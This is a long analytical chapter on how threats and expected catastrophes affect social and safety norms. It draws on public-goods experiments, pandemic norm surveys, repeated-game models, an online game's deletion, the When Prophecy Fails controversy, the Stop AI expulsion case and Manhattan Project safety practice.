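Comparisons between countries cannot easily show that a threat causes norms to change, so Szekely and colleagues created a threat and varied it. In 2018 they ran a 30-day online experiment with 286 people in Spain. On each of 28 days, a program sorted the participants into new groups of six and gave each person 100 points. Each person chose how many to put into a common pot and did not get those points back. They kept the rest if the pot reached 300 points, but risked losing it if the pot fell short. The risk was 90 per cent for half of the experiment and 60 per cent for the other half, and some participants faced the higher risk first while others started with the lower. Participants could not talk to each other and did not know who was in their group.

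A fair share was 50 points. Every day the participants also estimated how much the others would give and how much the others thought one ought to give, which are the two expectations in Bicchieri's definition of a norm. The researchers paid them for accurate estimates and used the answers to calculate

norm strength = consistency × accuracy × specificity

Consistency is how much the members of a group agree in their expectations. Accuracy is how well those expectations match what the others give and believe. Specificity is how narrow the range of acceptable contributions is. A group that scores 0.90 on all three has a norm strength of 0.73, and one that scores 0.93 on all three has 0.80. Random answers would give about 0.42. Norm strength doesn't depend on what the norm requires, so a group whose members all rightly expected each other to give nothing would also have a strong norm.

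Norm strength averaged 0.80 at high risk and 0.72 at low risk. Contributions averaged 52 points at high risk and 48 at low risk. The difference is small, but the averages fall on either side of the 50 points a group needed from each member. Groups reached the threshold in 75 per cent of cases at high risk and 48 per cent at low risk.

The researchers also checked that norms influenced what people gave. On eight of the days, they asked participants what they would contribute in hypothetical groups. If most of the others gave less than 50 points and thought that was enough, participants said they would give 34 on average. The average was 44 if most gave at least 50 but did not think one had to, 49 if most thought one ought to give at least 50 but gave less, and 52 if most thought one ought to give at least 50 and did. Other people's opinions had more effect than their behaviour, even though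 opinions could not reduce anyone's points. However, 37 per cent of participants said they would give about the same whatever the others did or thought.

On the last day, participants could punish others by taking points from them. They assigned 6.2 points of punishment on average to people who had given less than 50, and 2.3 to people who had given exactly 50. Participants who had just spent two weeks at high risk punished low contributors slightly more than those coming from low risk (6.7 points against 5.8), but the difference could be due to chance.

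When the risk rose halfway through, contributions rose at once to 52 points and stayed there. When the risk fell, contributions started at 49 points and declined by about a third of a point per day. Szekely and colleagues concluded that strong norms can slow how quickly people change their behaviour after a danger eases.

### Norms or incentives

The experiment seems to confirm the theory, but raising the risk also changed the incentive to give. Someone who gives 50 points in a successful group keeps 50. Someone who gives nothing in a failing group keeps an average of 10 points at the high risk and 40 at the low risk. Success is therefore worth 40 points more than failure at the high risk, but only 10 more at the low risk.

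This makes a large difference even to a participant who cares about nothing but her own points. Suppose she believes that her group will certainly fail without her 50 points and will succeed with probability s if she gives them. If p is the risk of losing everything after a failure, giving 50 points is worth

50s + 50(1 − s)(1 − p)

and giving nothing is worth 100(1 − p). At a risk of 90 per cent, she should contribute if she thinks the chance of success is above 11 per cent. At 60 per cent, she should do so only if she thinks it is above 67 per cent. She would give more readily at the high risk without following any norm.

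The incentives could also explain why the measured norms were stronger. When the risk is 90 per cent, giving 50 points is the obvious choice, so people will agree with one another and guess one another's contributions correctly. At 60 per cent the best choice is less clear, so their guesses will vary more.

This result is arguably what the theory predicts, since threats are supposed to strengthen norms by making cooperation more valuable. But the experiment can show only a limited amount about safety norms in organisations. Its participants knew that 300 points would prevent the loss for certain and that nothing else would, and no rival group could bring the loss about before they had finished contributing. A greater danger gives engineers who fear a reckless competitor more reason to do whatever works, but they can't be certain what that is.

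Szekely and colleagues point out another limit. If the risk were below 50 per cent, a norm of contributing would leave a group worse off on average. At 40 per cent, for example, each member could expect to keep 60 points by contributing nothing and 50 by contributing. The losses in the experiment were also temporary, because everyone received another 100 points the next morning.

### The same experiment in a pandemic

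In June 2020, when Spain required masks and restricted access to public places, the researchers repeated the experiment with 293 new people. They expected a real threat to make the participants more cooperative and their norms stronger. Vriens, Szekely and colleagues (2024) report in *Assessing the effects of pandemic risk on cooperation and social norms* that it mostly did not. Average contributions were 49.6 points in 2018 and 50.4 in 2020, and the share of groups that reached the threshold went from 62 to 63 per cent. Neither change was statistically significant. Norm strength rose from 0.75 to 0.77, a significant but very small increase.

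The averages conceal some larger changes, which depended on the order in which people faced the two risks.

| Order and risk | Norm strength, 2018 | Norm strength, 2020 | Groups reaching 300, 2018 | Groups reaching 300, 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk first: 60% | 0.68 | 0.73 | 49% | 62% |
| Low risk first: then 90% | 0.81 | 0.85 | 67% | 81% |
| High risk first: 90% | 0.77 | 0.77 | 82% | 78% |
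| High risk first: then 60% | 0.75 | 0.71 | 47% | 31% |

Norms were stronger at the 90 per cent risk in both years and both orders. Averaged over the two orders, the higher risk added about 0.08 to norm strength in 2018 and 0.09 in 2020, whereas the pandemic added less than 0.02. People's norms about contributing responded to a danger that contributions could avert, but hardly changed with the pandemic, which contributions could not stop.

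When the risk fell in the 2020 run, contributions dropped at once to 45 points instead of declining slowly as in the earlier run. This was lower than the contributions of people who had faced the low risk from the start. Only one of the two runs therefore supports the idea that a strong norm outlasts the danger behind it.

The comparison between the two years is imperfect because the participants in 2020 were younger, and 83 per cent of them were students, compared with half in 2018. At the high risk they also had little room to improve, because any contribution above an average of 50 was wasted. Vriens and colleagues think the game may have seemed too abstract to relate to a disease. They also suggest that different threats strengthen different norms, so a pandemic might strengthen norms of hygiene, while a hurricane might strengthen norms of helping.

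### Hand washing and headphones

A much larger survey supports that suggestion. Andrighetto and colleagues surveyed people in 43 countries in 2019 and put the same questions to new samples between March and July 2020, reaching 30,431 people in all. The researchers asked people how tight their societies were and how often they confronted, avoided or gossiped about those who behaved badly. They also asked about breaches of particular norms, such as listening to music on headphones at a funeral, and in which of six situations people should wash their hands.

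Tightness fell slightly, although the researchers had expected norms to become stronger in general. Seven of the 43 countries became significantly looser, one became significantly tighter, and the other 35 showed no significant change. People also reported punishing bad behaviour slightly less often, and their views on breaches such as wearing headphones at a funeral showed no consistent change. Norms about hand washing, however, became stronger in 41 of the 42 countries with usable answers. The average number of situations in which people thought it necessary rose from 4.1 to 4.5. Relative to how much individuals differ, this rise was about three times as large as the fall in tightness.

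In countries where people were more afraid of the virus, hand-washing norms rose more and tightness fell more. These associations were weak, and with only about forty countries they could have other causes. Still, they are hard to reconcile with the idea that fear tightens all norms.

The survey has its own weaknesses. Many of the respondents were students in large cities. On hand-washing, respondents were asked what they thought people should do, not what they expected of others. The second round took place only months into the pandemic, and cultures may take far longer to tighten. If so, the theory could still be right about societies, but the tightening might come too late for an organisation that expects a catastrophe within a few years.

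Later surveys also show little sign that norms tightened after a delay. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) compared answers from 2023 and 2024 with those from a survey twenty years earlier. People had become more tolerant overall, for example of crying or wearing headphones in public, but less tolerant of arguing and flirting. Because the study covers only two points in time, it cannot isolate the effect of the pandemic.

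War is a more visible threat than a virus and might affect norms differently. *Nothing Ever Happened?*, a study of Ukraine before and during the full-scale Russian invasion, tested whether a severe crisis makes people more attached to conformity and tradition. Trust in the country's institutions rose in 2022, but most of the increase had gone by late 2024. People felt closer to their own group and prayed somewhat more often, but most of their other attitudes were back near pre-war levels. Individuals' attitudes had changed a good deal, but about as many people had moved in one direction as in the other. The study is only indirect evidence about norms because it measured attitudes.

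The main evidence on the other side is in *Do Disasters Affect the Tightness of Social Norms?* (Winkler, 2021). Winkler combined three large international surveys with records of wars, epidemics, and natural and economic disasters. He compared people interviewed in the weeks before a disaster with people interviewed in the weeks after it, and found that disasters led to tighter norms. This directly challenges the view that threats affect only the norms that help against them, and slow cultural change cannot explain a difference that appears within weeks. Perhaps many kinds of disaster tighten norms in general and Covid-19 did not. Andrighetto and colleagues suspect that people respond differently to an invisible threat than to an earthquake or a war. If they are right, members of an organisation who fear a danger nobody can yet see will probably respond more as people did to the pandemic.

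### Queues in Rome

Even a norm that changes in response to a threat may not keep up with it. In *Risk, sanctions and norm change*, Vriens, Andrighetto and Tummolini (2024) tracked the social distancing norm in Rome from June 2021 to February 2022, surveying 1,977 residents in ten rounds with new respondents each time. Respondents saw a picture of a supermarket queue and moved a slider to estimate how far apart people would stand, how far apart others thought people should stand, and how close someone could come before others objected.

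The official minimum was one metre throughout. Over the summer, weekly deaths from Covid-19 in the surrounding region fell from 74 to 7, and the distance respondents expected others to keep fell from 103 centimetres to 95. Deaths were rising again by October, but the expected distance kept falling until mid-November, when it reached 92 centimetres. It then rose a little but stayed below a metre, even when deaths reached 123 a week in February. Vaccination may explain part of this, since the same number of deaths may have frightened people less by then.

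Respondents' estimates of the distance others thought right hardly changed, staying between 104 and 112 centimetres. But they became less confident that people would keep to the rule and that anyone would object if they did not. In June they expected others to object at a distance of 91 centimetres, and by August only at about 80. Staff could likewise become less confident that colleagues will carry out a safety check, or object when someone skips it, even if they all still think the check is important.

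The researchers also asked respondents whether they would say something if someone in the queue stood too close. When the researchers added that most people in Rome kept their distance, the share willing to speak up fell by 18 percentage points. Some respondents explained that a single breach did not matter much if everybody else was behaving well. When the researchers said instead that most people approved of speaking up, the share rose by 7 points. Many respondents were afraid of an aggressive reaction, and support from others eased that fear. The answers were hypothetical, but they suggest that managers who tell staff that everyone takes safety seriously could make them less likely to challenge a colleague.

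### A test inside organisations

On balance, a threat seems to strengthen the particular norm that people see as the answer to it, not norms in general. This conclusion is tentative, both because of Winkler's findings and because the evidence comes from strangers in an online game and from the general public. Neither group was running anything dangerous.

Hospitals offer a closer comparison, because hand hygiene is a safety norm at work and researchers can count how often staff follow it. *Hand Hygiene Practices during the COVID-19 Pandemic in Northern Italy* found that staff in three hospitals cleaned their hands on 68 per cent of the occasions when they should have, and cites studies elsewhere in which compliance peaked at 100 per cent. Fear of infection may have helped, but the Italian hospitals had also put up posters, trained their staff and audited them. Such campaigns can work without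 a pandemic. *Hand hygiene after the COVID-19 pandemic* reports that a campaign in a Vietnamese maternity and gynaecology centre raised compliance from 21.5 per cent in 2010 to 75.1 per cent in 2018.

A better study would have to separate the effect of the threat from the effect of what managers do about it. It could follow teams in several organisations that do dangerous work, including AI companies, for two years or more. Every month, researchers would ask staff how likely they thought a catastrophe was and how soon it might come. They would also ask, as in the Spanish experiment, what staff expected of their colleagues and what they thought their colleagues expected of them. The questions should cover a rule that plainly protects against the feared danger, a safety rule unrelated to it, and an ordinary office rule such as the one on expense claims. They should also cover a slow safety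 review that some staff see as protection and others as a dangerous delay.

Questionnaires would not be enough, since people can sincerely support a rule and still hurry through it. Tanabe, Tsukawaki and Arai (2025), in *The impact of COVID-19 on the physicians' hand hygiene adherence*, used sensors under the sanitiser dispensers in a Japanese hospital to track each doctor's compliance monthly from 2019 to 2023. The equivalent for a safety review would be records of how long reviewers spent on each file, how many tests they skipped and how many exceptions managers signed. *Changes in Alcohol-Based Handrub Usage Among Hospital Staff* (2026) notes that electronic systems may not record whether staff clean their hands properly or at the right moment. Review records would have similar gaps, so somebody should also check a sample of the reviews manually.

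To isolate the threat's effect, the researchers could give a random half of the teams an accurate briefing on a newly discovered danger and give the rest the same briefing three months later. The briefing would not mention any rules, and managers would not start a safety campaign in the meantime. If Gelfand's theory applies, the teams briefed first should become stricter about everything, including expense claims. If threats strengthen only the norms that protect against them, those teams should follow the plainly protective rule more closely and treat the other two much as before. The slow review would be the most informative, because the same briefing could lead some teams to read the files more carefully and others to sign them sooner.

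## Does expecting the end weaken norms?

The participants in the Spanish experiment could avert the loss by contributing, so a greater danger gave them more reason to cooperate. People who think the end will come whatever they do don't have that reason. They also have less to lose by cheating a colleague, because they may not have to face him afterwards. The prospect of having to do so normally keeps many people honest even if they are not especially virtuous.

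### How much future cooperation needs

Game theorists study this problem with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which the same two players meet round after round. In the earlier example of the two teams with safety reviews, each team now gets R = 3 (the reward for cooperating) if both do the review and P = 1 if both skip it. A team that skips alone gets T = 5 (the temptation to cheat).

Suppose each team does its reviews for as long as the other does, and stops for good after the first breach. A team that skips now gains 2 points at once and then loses 2 points in every later round. Whether this is worth it depends on δ, a number between 0 and 1 by which the team multiplies a payoff for each round it has to wait. Doing the reviews for ever is worth R/(1 − δ), and skipping is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). The threat of ending cooperation therefore keeps both teams honest only if

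δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P)

With these payoffs, δ has to be at least 0.5. Expecting a catastrophe lowers δ. Let h be the chance in each round that everything ends, and let β be how much a team would value the next round if it were certain to come. Then δ = β(1 − h). The table uses β = 0.95.

| Chance of the end per round (h) | δ | Value of doing the reviews | Value of skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 60.0 | 24.0 |
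| 0.1 | 0.855 | 20.7 | 10.9 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 7.0 | 6.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.475 | 5.7 | 5.9 |

Cooperation easily survives a 10 per cent chance of the end in each round and fails at 50 per cent, with the tipping point at about 47 per cent. The effect of a given belief therefore depends heavily on how long a round is. Someone who thinks the world has a 50 per cent chance of ending within a year is giving it only about a 1.3 per cent chance of ending each week. Colleagues who deal with each other every week would then have a δ of about 0.986, so this belief would hardly affect their cooperation.

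That assumes colleagues notice a breach within the week. If a breach goes unnoticed for k weeks, the cheat collects the temptation payoff k times before anyone responds, and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ 0.5. Colleagues notice a missed meeting at once, but they may take a year to find out that a reviewer has been signing files without reading them. Over 52 weeks the discount is again 0.475, below the 0.5 required. On this reasoning, expecting a catastrophe should first weaken the rules whose breaches take longest to discover, which include many safety rules.

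The model leaves out people who follow a norm for its own sake. It also treats h as fixed, which is reasonable for people waiting for an asteroid. But teams that are building the dangerous thing make the end more likely by skipping reviews. Suppose h is 50 per cent while both teams do their reviews and rises to 60 per cent once either stops. Skipping is then worth 5.6 points and carrying on is worth 5.7, so even selfish teams would keep the rule. They would have to believe that their own reviews make a difference, though, and people who think a rival will cause the catastrophe anyway may not believe that.

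### Games with a known last round

A catastrophe with a known date is worse for cooperation than one that could happen at any time. If two players know that their game will last ten rounds, neither can punish cheating in the tenth, so selfish players will both cheat in that round. They then have no reason to cooperate in the ninth, because both will cheat in the tenth whatever happens. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so selfish players who follow it, and expect each other to follow it, never cooperate.

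Real players do cooperate in such games. *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2017) combines a reanalysis of earlier experiments with a new one, because more than fifty years of research had not settled whether players cooperate less as they gain experience. The set-up of the game significantly affected how much people cooperated at the start. If everyone had reasoned backwards from the last round, the set-up would have made no difference.

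Most experiments are too short to show where this learning ends. In *Resilient cooperators stabilize long-run cooperation in the finitely repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Mao, Dworkin and colleagues (2017) had 94 people play up to 400 ten-round games over twenty consecutive weekdays. As players learned to cheat before their partners did, cheating typically began in earlier rounds each day, but this shift stopped after about a week. About 40 per cent of the players kept cooperating even though it considerably reduced their payoffs. The researchers' learning model predicts that a large enough minority of these cooperators can permanently stop cooperation from unravelling, even if everyone else is selfish.

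Players thus had to go through many endings before they learned to exploit one. Nobody gets this practice with a real catastrophe, so people who face one for the first time may behave more like the players on the first day, when cooperation lasted longest. If people like the stubborn minority resign from an organisation because they are worried about where it is heading, the organisation loses their good conduct, and their more calculating colleagues may lose their reason to behave well.

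### The last weeks of an online world

Laboratory games are short and abstract, but *I Would Not Plant Apple Trees If the World Will Be Wiped* (Kang, Blackburn and colleagues, 2017) studied people who had spent weeks building up an online world that was about to be deleted. ArcheAge is an online fantasy game in which players fight, farm, trade and build houses. Before its release, the Korean company XLGames ran a closed trial from 8 December 2011 to 20 February 2012, then deleted every character and everything they owned. The researchers obtained logs containing 275 million records of actions by 81,174 players.

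The game let players kill others of their own race, but classed this as murder and penalised it. The penalties stopped mattering as the deletion approached. Murders peaked early, fell relative to permitted battle kills, then began to rise again in roughly the last third of the trial. But only 334 players murdered anyone in the last two weeks, or 0.4 per cent of everyone who had joined. The share among those still playing must have been higher, since most people had tried the game only briefly. The researchers sorted the 334 into four groups by their activities. Murders rose sharply at the end in one group, although its members had not been complete pacifists before.

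If anything, most players became a little more sociable. The mood in players' group chats held steady or improved. On their last day, players who stayed to the end sent more mail, exchanged more items and formed more parties than usual.

Kang and colleagues also compared these players with people who had quit earlier. For each player, they looked for actions that were unusually frequent on the last day (more than two standard deviations above that player's average). Killing other players ranked sixth among such actions for the quitters and 48th for those who stayed. Neither group had reason to fear a penalty on its last day, so a lack of future consequences cannot explain the difference. The researchers suggest that the quitters had lost their attachment to the game, while the others still felt some loyalty to it and were leaving together. The logs are not enough to rule out another explanation,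 that players who enjoyed killing were more likely to quit.

The players who stayed did give up on long-term projects. They completed fewer quests and stopped improving their characters. They also made more items, even though the process can fail and waste the materials. Kang and colleagues think the players accepted this risk because losing materials no longer mattered.

This finding is less reassuring for safety work than the low murder count, because much of that work, like levelling up a character, brings no immediate reward. Staff who expect the end could stay kind and honest with each other but stop training their successors or repairing faults that will matter in three years. Salamon wants people to keep making slow investments of this sort when they do not know how long they have.

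The logs record what people did when punishment lost its force, and they are better evidence of this than a survey about imaginary disasters, but they reveal very little about fear. Nobody was going to die, and XLGames had already run three such trials, so players could expect the game to return. Killing is also part of the fun in games of this kind, so the norm against it is much weaker than in life. Giving up on quests was sensible once the deletion was certain, but a person who thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-three chance of happening will probably still need whatever she neglects.

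### When the end does not come

The best-known study of people who expected the end has turned out to be unreliable. In 1954 Dorothy Martin, who lived near Chicago, announced that aliens had warned her of a great flood on 21 December and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter infiltrated her group with several paid observers. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) they reported that when neither the flood nor the saucers arrived, the committed members believed more firmly and began to recruit eagerly, though they had avoided publicity before. The case helped to launch Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel discomfort when their beliefs clash with the facts or with their own actions, and change something to relieve it.

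If the story were true, it would be a warning to any organisation that suspends its rules because it expects a catastrophe by a certain date. When the date passed, its members might cling to their belief and to the exceptions they had based on it.

In *Debunking "When Prophecy Fails"* (2025), Thomas Kelly compared the book with Festinger's newly unsealed papers and with UFO magazines of the period, and concluded that its story is largely false. The group had been recruiting for months. Charles Laughead, a doctor, and his wife Lillian were Martin's most important followers. He had sent the prophecy to editors, and a magazine printed it in September 1954, although according to the book none of the recipients had published it. Three days before the flood was due, Riecken wrote in his notes that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing".

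The researchers had also interfered with what they were observing. One observer invented a dream about a flood and faked messages from space. Martin's followers looked up to another observer, Riecken, as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. On the night the saucers failed to appear, he ridiculed Martin's first explanation and walked out of the house. Laughead went after him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead told him, "I've turned my back on the world. I can't afford to doubt." Riecken went back in and declared that his doubts had gone. Martin cheered up at once and wrote a new message saying that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers, who had mostly refused interviews until then, eagerly shared it with the press. This new enthusiasm for publicity is the book's main evidence.

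The group soon broke up. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she had not really expected the saucers to pick her up physically. Her later followers published 24 volumes of her teachings, which contain no defence of the prophecy. Kelly concedes that members kept believing for some days, and he found no record that the Laugheads ever formally recanted.

In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas defends the theory by arguing that Kelly's focus on recruiting is narrow, because Martin and the Laugheads became more committed to their belief in UFOs after the prophecy failed. Kelly answers that only belief in the specific prophecy counts, since belief in aliens was common in their circle and did not depend on Martin. A sympathetic reader of the book could also see Martin's remark to the magazine as an attempt to explain the failure away, the kind of response the theory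 would predict.

In *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), a response to The New Yorker's coverage of the controversy, the psychologists Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones point out that cognitive dissonance theory never said that belief always intensifies or that the effect lasts. They add that the theory rests on thousands of later experiments. In one, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God afterwards believed more strongly in his divinity. A reader in the LessWrong discussion *Debunking When Prophecy Fails* noted the irony that, in Kelly's account, the researchers seem to have held on to their theory when their own prediction failed and set out to convert the world.

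These replies defend the general theory better than the case. Kelly also cites later studies of a Pentecostal group and a Baha'i group that predicted an apocalypse. After the predictions failed, the Pentecostals did not start recruiting more, and the Baha'i group lost members and enthusiasm. A group that has committed everything to a date seems more likely to break up when the date passes than to believe more firmly. Committing everything to a date would also be unsafe for people who run a reactor or a laboratory.

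### Stop AI and its co-founder

People who believe a catastrophe is coming sometimes have to enforce a norm on one of their own. Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco area that wants a permanent worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence. Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*, reports that Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter founded it in 2024 after a disagreement with another group, PauseAI, which allows only legal protest. The two wanted to practise civil disobedience, and Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's American branch, threw them out of PauseAI.

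Stop AI allowed its members to break the law but not to use violence. Members felt that the danger from AI entitled them to trespass, and in February 2025 some of them chained OpenAI's front door shut and sat down in front of it. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher who took part, later argued in court that the danger had made the blockade necessary. According to IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'*, a jury rejected this argument in June 2026, and she was sentenced to seven days in jail.

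That second norm came under strain in November 2025. Stop AI said publicly that Kirchner had renounced non-violence and had assaulted another member who refused to give him access to funds. The victim feared that Kirchner might get a weapon and use it against employees of AI companies. Members met Kirchner later the same day, and by their account he accepted responsibility and agreed to acknowledge publicly what he had done. They blocked his access to the money, expelled him and told the police about their fears.

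They were in contact with him until the evening of Thursday 20 November and did not think he was an immediate threat. The next morning they found his home unlocked and empty, and they alerted security staff at the main AI companies. OpenAI told its San Francisco employees to stay indoors that day after police received a call about a man allegedly making threats, according to WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*. A senior member of OpenAI's security team told staff there was no sign of an active threat.

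KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial* reported that a court issued a warrant for Kirchner's arrest after he missed a hearing on trespassing and other charges. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reported that nobody in the group had seen him since he vanished, and Goldman still described him as missing in April 2026. The account of the assault comes mainly from the group, which had a reputation to protect, and there is no account from Kirchner himself. Nobody can say with confidence what he intended or how much his beliefs about AI influenced him.

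His public argument is on record, however. Techdirt's *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric* quotes a press release in which he spoke of a "legal and moral obligation" to stop OpenAI, arguing that letting it build superintelligence amounted to allowing the murder of everyone on earth. He was explaining a peaceful blockade, and plenty of people hold similar views without hurting anyone. But the argument sets no limit on what a person may do, because almost any act looks like a lesser evil than everyone's death. The limit has to come from a separate rule that the group keeps whatever its members conclude about the danger.

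As in the repeated game, such a rule is hard to enforce on someone who believes that time has run out, because expulsion takes away his future in the group and he may not expect to have much of one. Whether or not Kirchner thought this way, several of the steps Stop AI took did not depend on what he valued. Withholding money makes it harder for a person to buy a weapon, and warning a company lets it lock its doors. Stop AI also acted within days, against one of its own founders. Even City Journal, which is very hostile to the movement, gave the group credit for alerting the police and making his disappearance public.

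The group's statement also told Kirchner that its members cared about him and that, as far as they knew, he had not yet crossed a line he could not come back from. One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that his work on AI had to end completely. The reader also thought it inappropriate to end the statement with a promise of victory on a day when hundreds of people were afraid of being attacked. The first objection is fair, since an easy return would suggest that the norm was negotiable. But someone who can hope to be forgiven has more reason not to cross that line, and the group could offer him sympathy without giving him back his old position.

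Another drawback of expulsion and bans is that they can remove chances to argue with people drawn to violence. In April 2026, someone tried to firebomb the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Stop AI said that the 20-year-old suspect had joined its online forum months earlier and asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned. He received a firm yes and stopped using the forum. On PauseAI's public server, a message linked to him had read, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Stop AI's rule kept talk of violence out of its forum, but it also meant that people there who shared his fears and rejected violence could no longer argue with him.

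Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who follows both groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic language can radicalise young, anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, replied that it would be wrong to blame violence on the existence of such groups, and that ignoring people's concerns can breed resentment. Two cases cannot settle whether the message is to blame, but any explanation based on belief alone must account for the many people who share the belief and harm nobody. Brandon Pho's *From hunger strikes to human barricades* (2026) describes a gap between how urgent AI safety advocates say the danger is and how willing they are to take drastic measures. The article opens with a 22-year-old on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters, a drastic measure that risked only his own life.

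## Organisations that hold the danger themselves: nuclear weapons, 1942 to 1962

Unlike the members of Stop AI, who fear a technology that other people are building, the scientists of the Manhattan Project built the thing they feared. Many joined the project, the American programme that made the first atomic bombs, because they thought Germany might get a bomb first. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American and Soviet officers expected a nuclear war at any moment while in charge of the weapons that could start one.

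### Safety in a race with Germany

The leaders of the Manhattan Project set up a Health Division in 1942 rather than leaving safety until after the war. According to the National Academies' *Evaluation of Manhattan Project Records for Veteran Health and Exposure Assessments* (2025), workers likely to be exposed to radiation usually carried two pen-sized detectors, and staff recorded their exposure every day. The limit for gamma radiation was 0.1 roentgen (a unit of exposure) in an eight-hour day. The division had introduced film badges by 1944 and began testing urine for plutonium in 1945.

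Staff counted only the lower of each day's two readings. The detectors tended to read too high after a knock or in damp air, so the lower figure was probably more accurate. The project also took its basic standards from pre-war medical radiology, so nobody had to invent them in a hurry.

Plutonium was new, so it required new precautions. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Safety* (2014) describes how the Chicago laboratory laid linoleum on its floors, gave people masks and rubber gloves, and banned eating. The other main sites had similar rules by mid-1944. Staff also swabbed workers' nostrils and treated a reading of 100 counts a minute as evidence that someone had inhaled plutonium dust.

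Some of these precautions also helped production, because spills wasted material that the project badly needed. In August 1944, Donald Mastick, a chemist at Los Alamos, accidentally swallowed about ten micrograms of plutonium. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Health Physics & Nuclear Medicine During the Manhattan Project*, the site's doctor pumped his stomach, and Mastick had to recover the plutonium from the contents himself.

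At Hanford, where reactors made the plutonium, safety and production could conflict. If the safety rods failed to drop, operators could stop the first reactor by flooding it with a boron solution, but this would probably have ruined the reactor. Engineers later replaced the solution with small boron balls that operators could remove after a shutdown. An emergency stop would then mean far less lost production, so a crew under pressure to produce had less reason to hesitate.

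Protection was much weaker against harm that took years to appear. Stafford Warren, the project's medical director, ranked medicine below winning the war. He thought normal industrial practice was good enough for atomic work and wanted special standards only where there was proof of "prompt, clear-cut biological changes". Anyone who wanted more protection therefore had to prove the danger, which was impossible to do in time for a cancer that takes twenty years to develop. On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers likewise had to prove that launching was dangerous.

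The monitoring had gaps as well. The health teams were often short of staff, and by 1944 Los Alamos was so short of detectors that it started to develop its own. Women often got no dosimeter. The National Academies found that a zero in a worker's record sometimes means nobody measured the exposure. Radioactive waste leaked into the land around the sites, and much of it reached the Columbia and Clinch rivers.

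Even research meant to protect workers did harm. Near the end of the war, doctors began injecting people with plutonium to learn how fast the body gets rid of it and what damage it does. They injected eleven people in Rochester alone, and the experiments stayed secret for decades.

The official accident figures miss nearly all of this because they cover only injuries that people noticed at the time. Between January 1943 and June 1945 the project recorded 62 deaths and 3,879 disabling injuries, about 62 per cent below the level in private industry, and the National Safety Council gave it an award. That is an impressive record for a rushed programme that used explosives and high voltages.

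### The atmosphere and the two deaths

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, and their fusion might release enough energy to set off the nitrogen around them. Such a fire can spread only if

energy released by fusion > energy lost as radiation

for each volume of hot gas. Hans Bethe and others calculated that the losses would exceed the gains, so the reaction would die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a Los Alamos report dated August 1946, thirteen months after the first test.

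This was a serious safety check, and the physicists did it even though they feared that Germany was ahead. Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, later wrote that it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to take a chance of ending humanity. But the check disrupted little, because it occupied only a few theorists while everyone else kept working. Its result allowed the project to continue, so Compton and his colleagues never had to decide whether to stop the work for a risk that they could neither confirm nor rule out.

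The project's two fatal criticality accidents are harder to blame on the race. Both happened during experiments that brought plutonium close to the point at which a chain reaction sustains itself. Harry Daghlian was working alone at night in August 1945 when he dropped a metal brick onto the plutonium assembly. Louis Slotin was showing colleagues a similar experiment in May 1946, using a screwdriver to hold two parts of the assembly apart, and the screwdriver slipped. Both men died of radiation sickness.

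Japan had announced its surrender before either accident, so neither man was hurrying to beat an enemy. Wartime work may have taught them to accept such methods, but Slotin had also done the experiment many times without harm, which fits the normalisation of deviance better than fear. Having a second person in the room was not enough to prevent an accident either, since several colleagues were watching Slotin and none of them stopped him.

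### Rotblat's departure

The Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat came to Los Alamos from Britain to help make a bomb that would deter Hitler from using one. In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a 1985 essay, he describes how he lost faith in that purpose. In March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked at dinner that the real aim was to subdue the Soviets, who were then allies. Rotblat also noticed how long the work was taking the Americans, and reasoned that the Germans were unlikely to finish first. By the end of the year it was clear that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

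Under the earlier formula for a race, once the rival drops out, the only remaining risk comes from one's own work. Any cut in safety then increases the total risk, and there is no longer a more dangerous competitor to justify it.

The work went on nevertheless. Rotblat asked colleagues why they stayed, both before he left and long afterwards. The most common answer was scientific curiosity about whether the calculations were right. Others thought that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. In Rotblat's view, the scientists who gave these reasons were the ones with a social conscience, and most of the rest were content to let others decide what to do with their work.

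These reasons did not depend on the threat of a German bomb, which helps to explain why the urgency outlasted that threat. People who had joined out of fear of a German bomb now also had an interesting problem, a career and the war with Japan to keep them working. The war with Japan was a real reason to stay, but it was not the reason the bomb had first seemed necessary, so the physicists needed to decide again how much risk to accept.

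Secrecy made that decision less likely. When Rotblat asked to leave, the security staff produced a file accusing him of planning to pass secrets to the Soviets. He showed that much of it was invented, and the intelligence chief admitted it was worthless but still forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving. The official story was that he was worried about his wife in Poland, so his colleagues could not learn from his departure that he thought the emergency was over.

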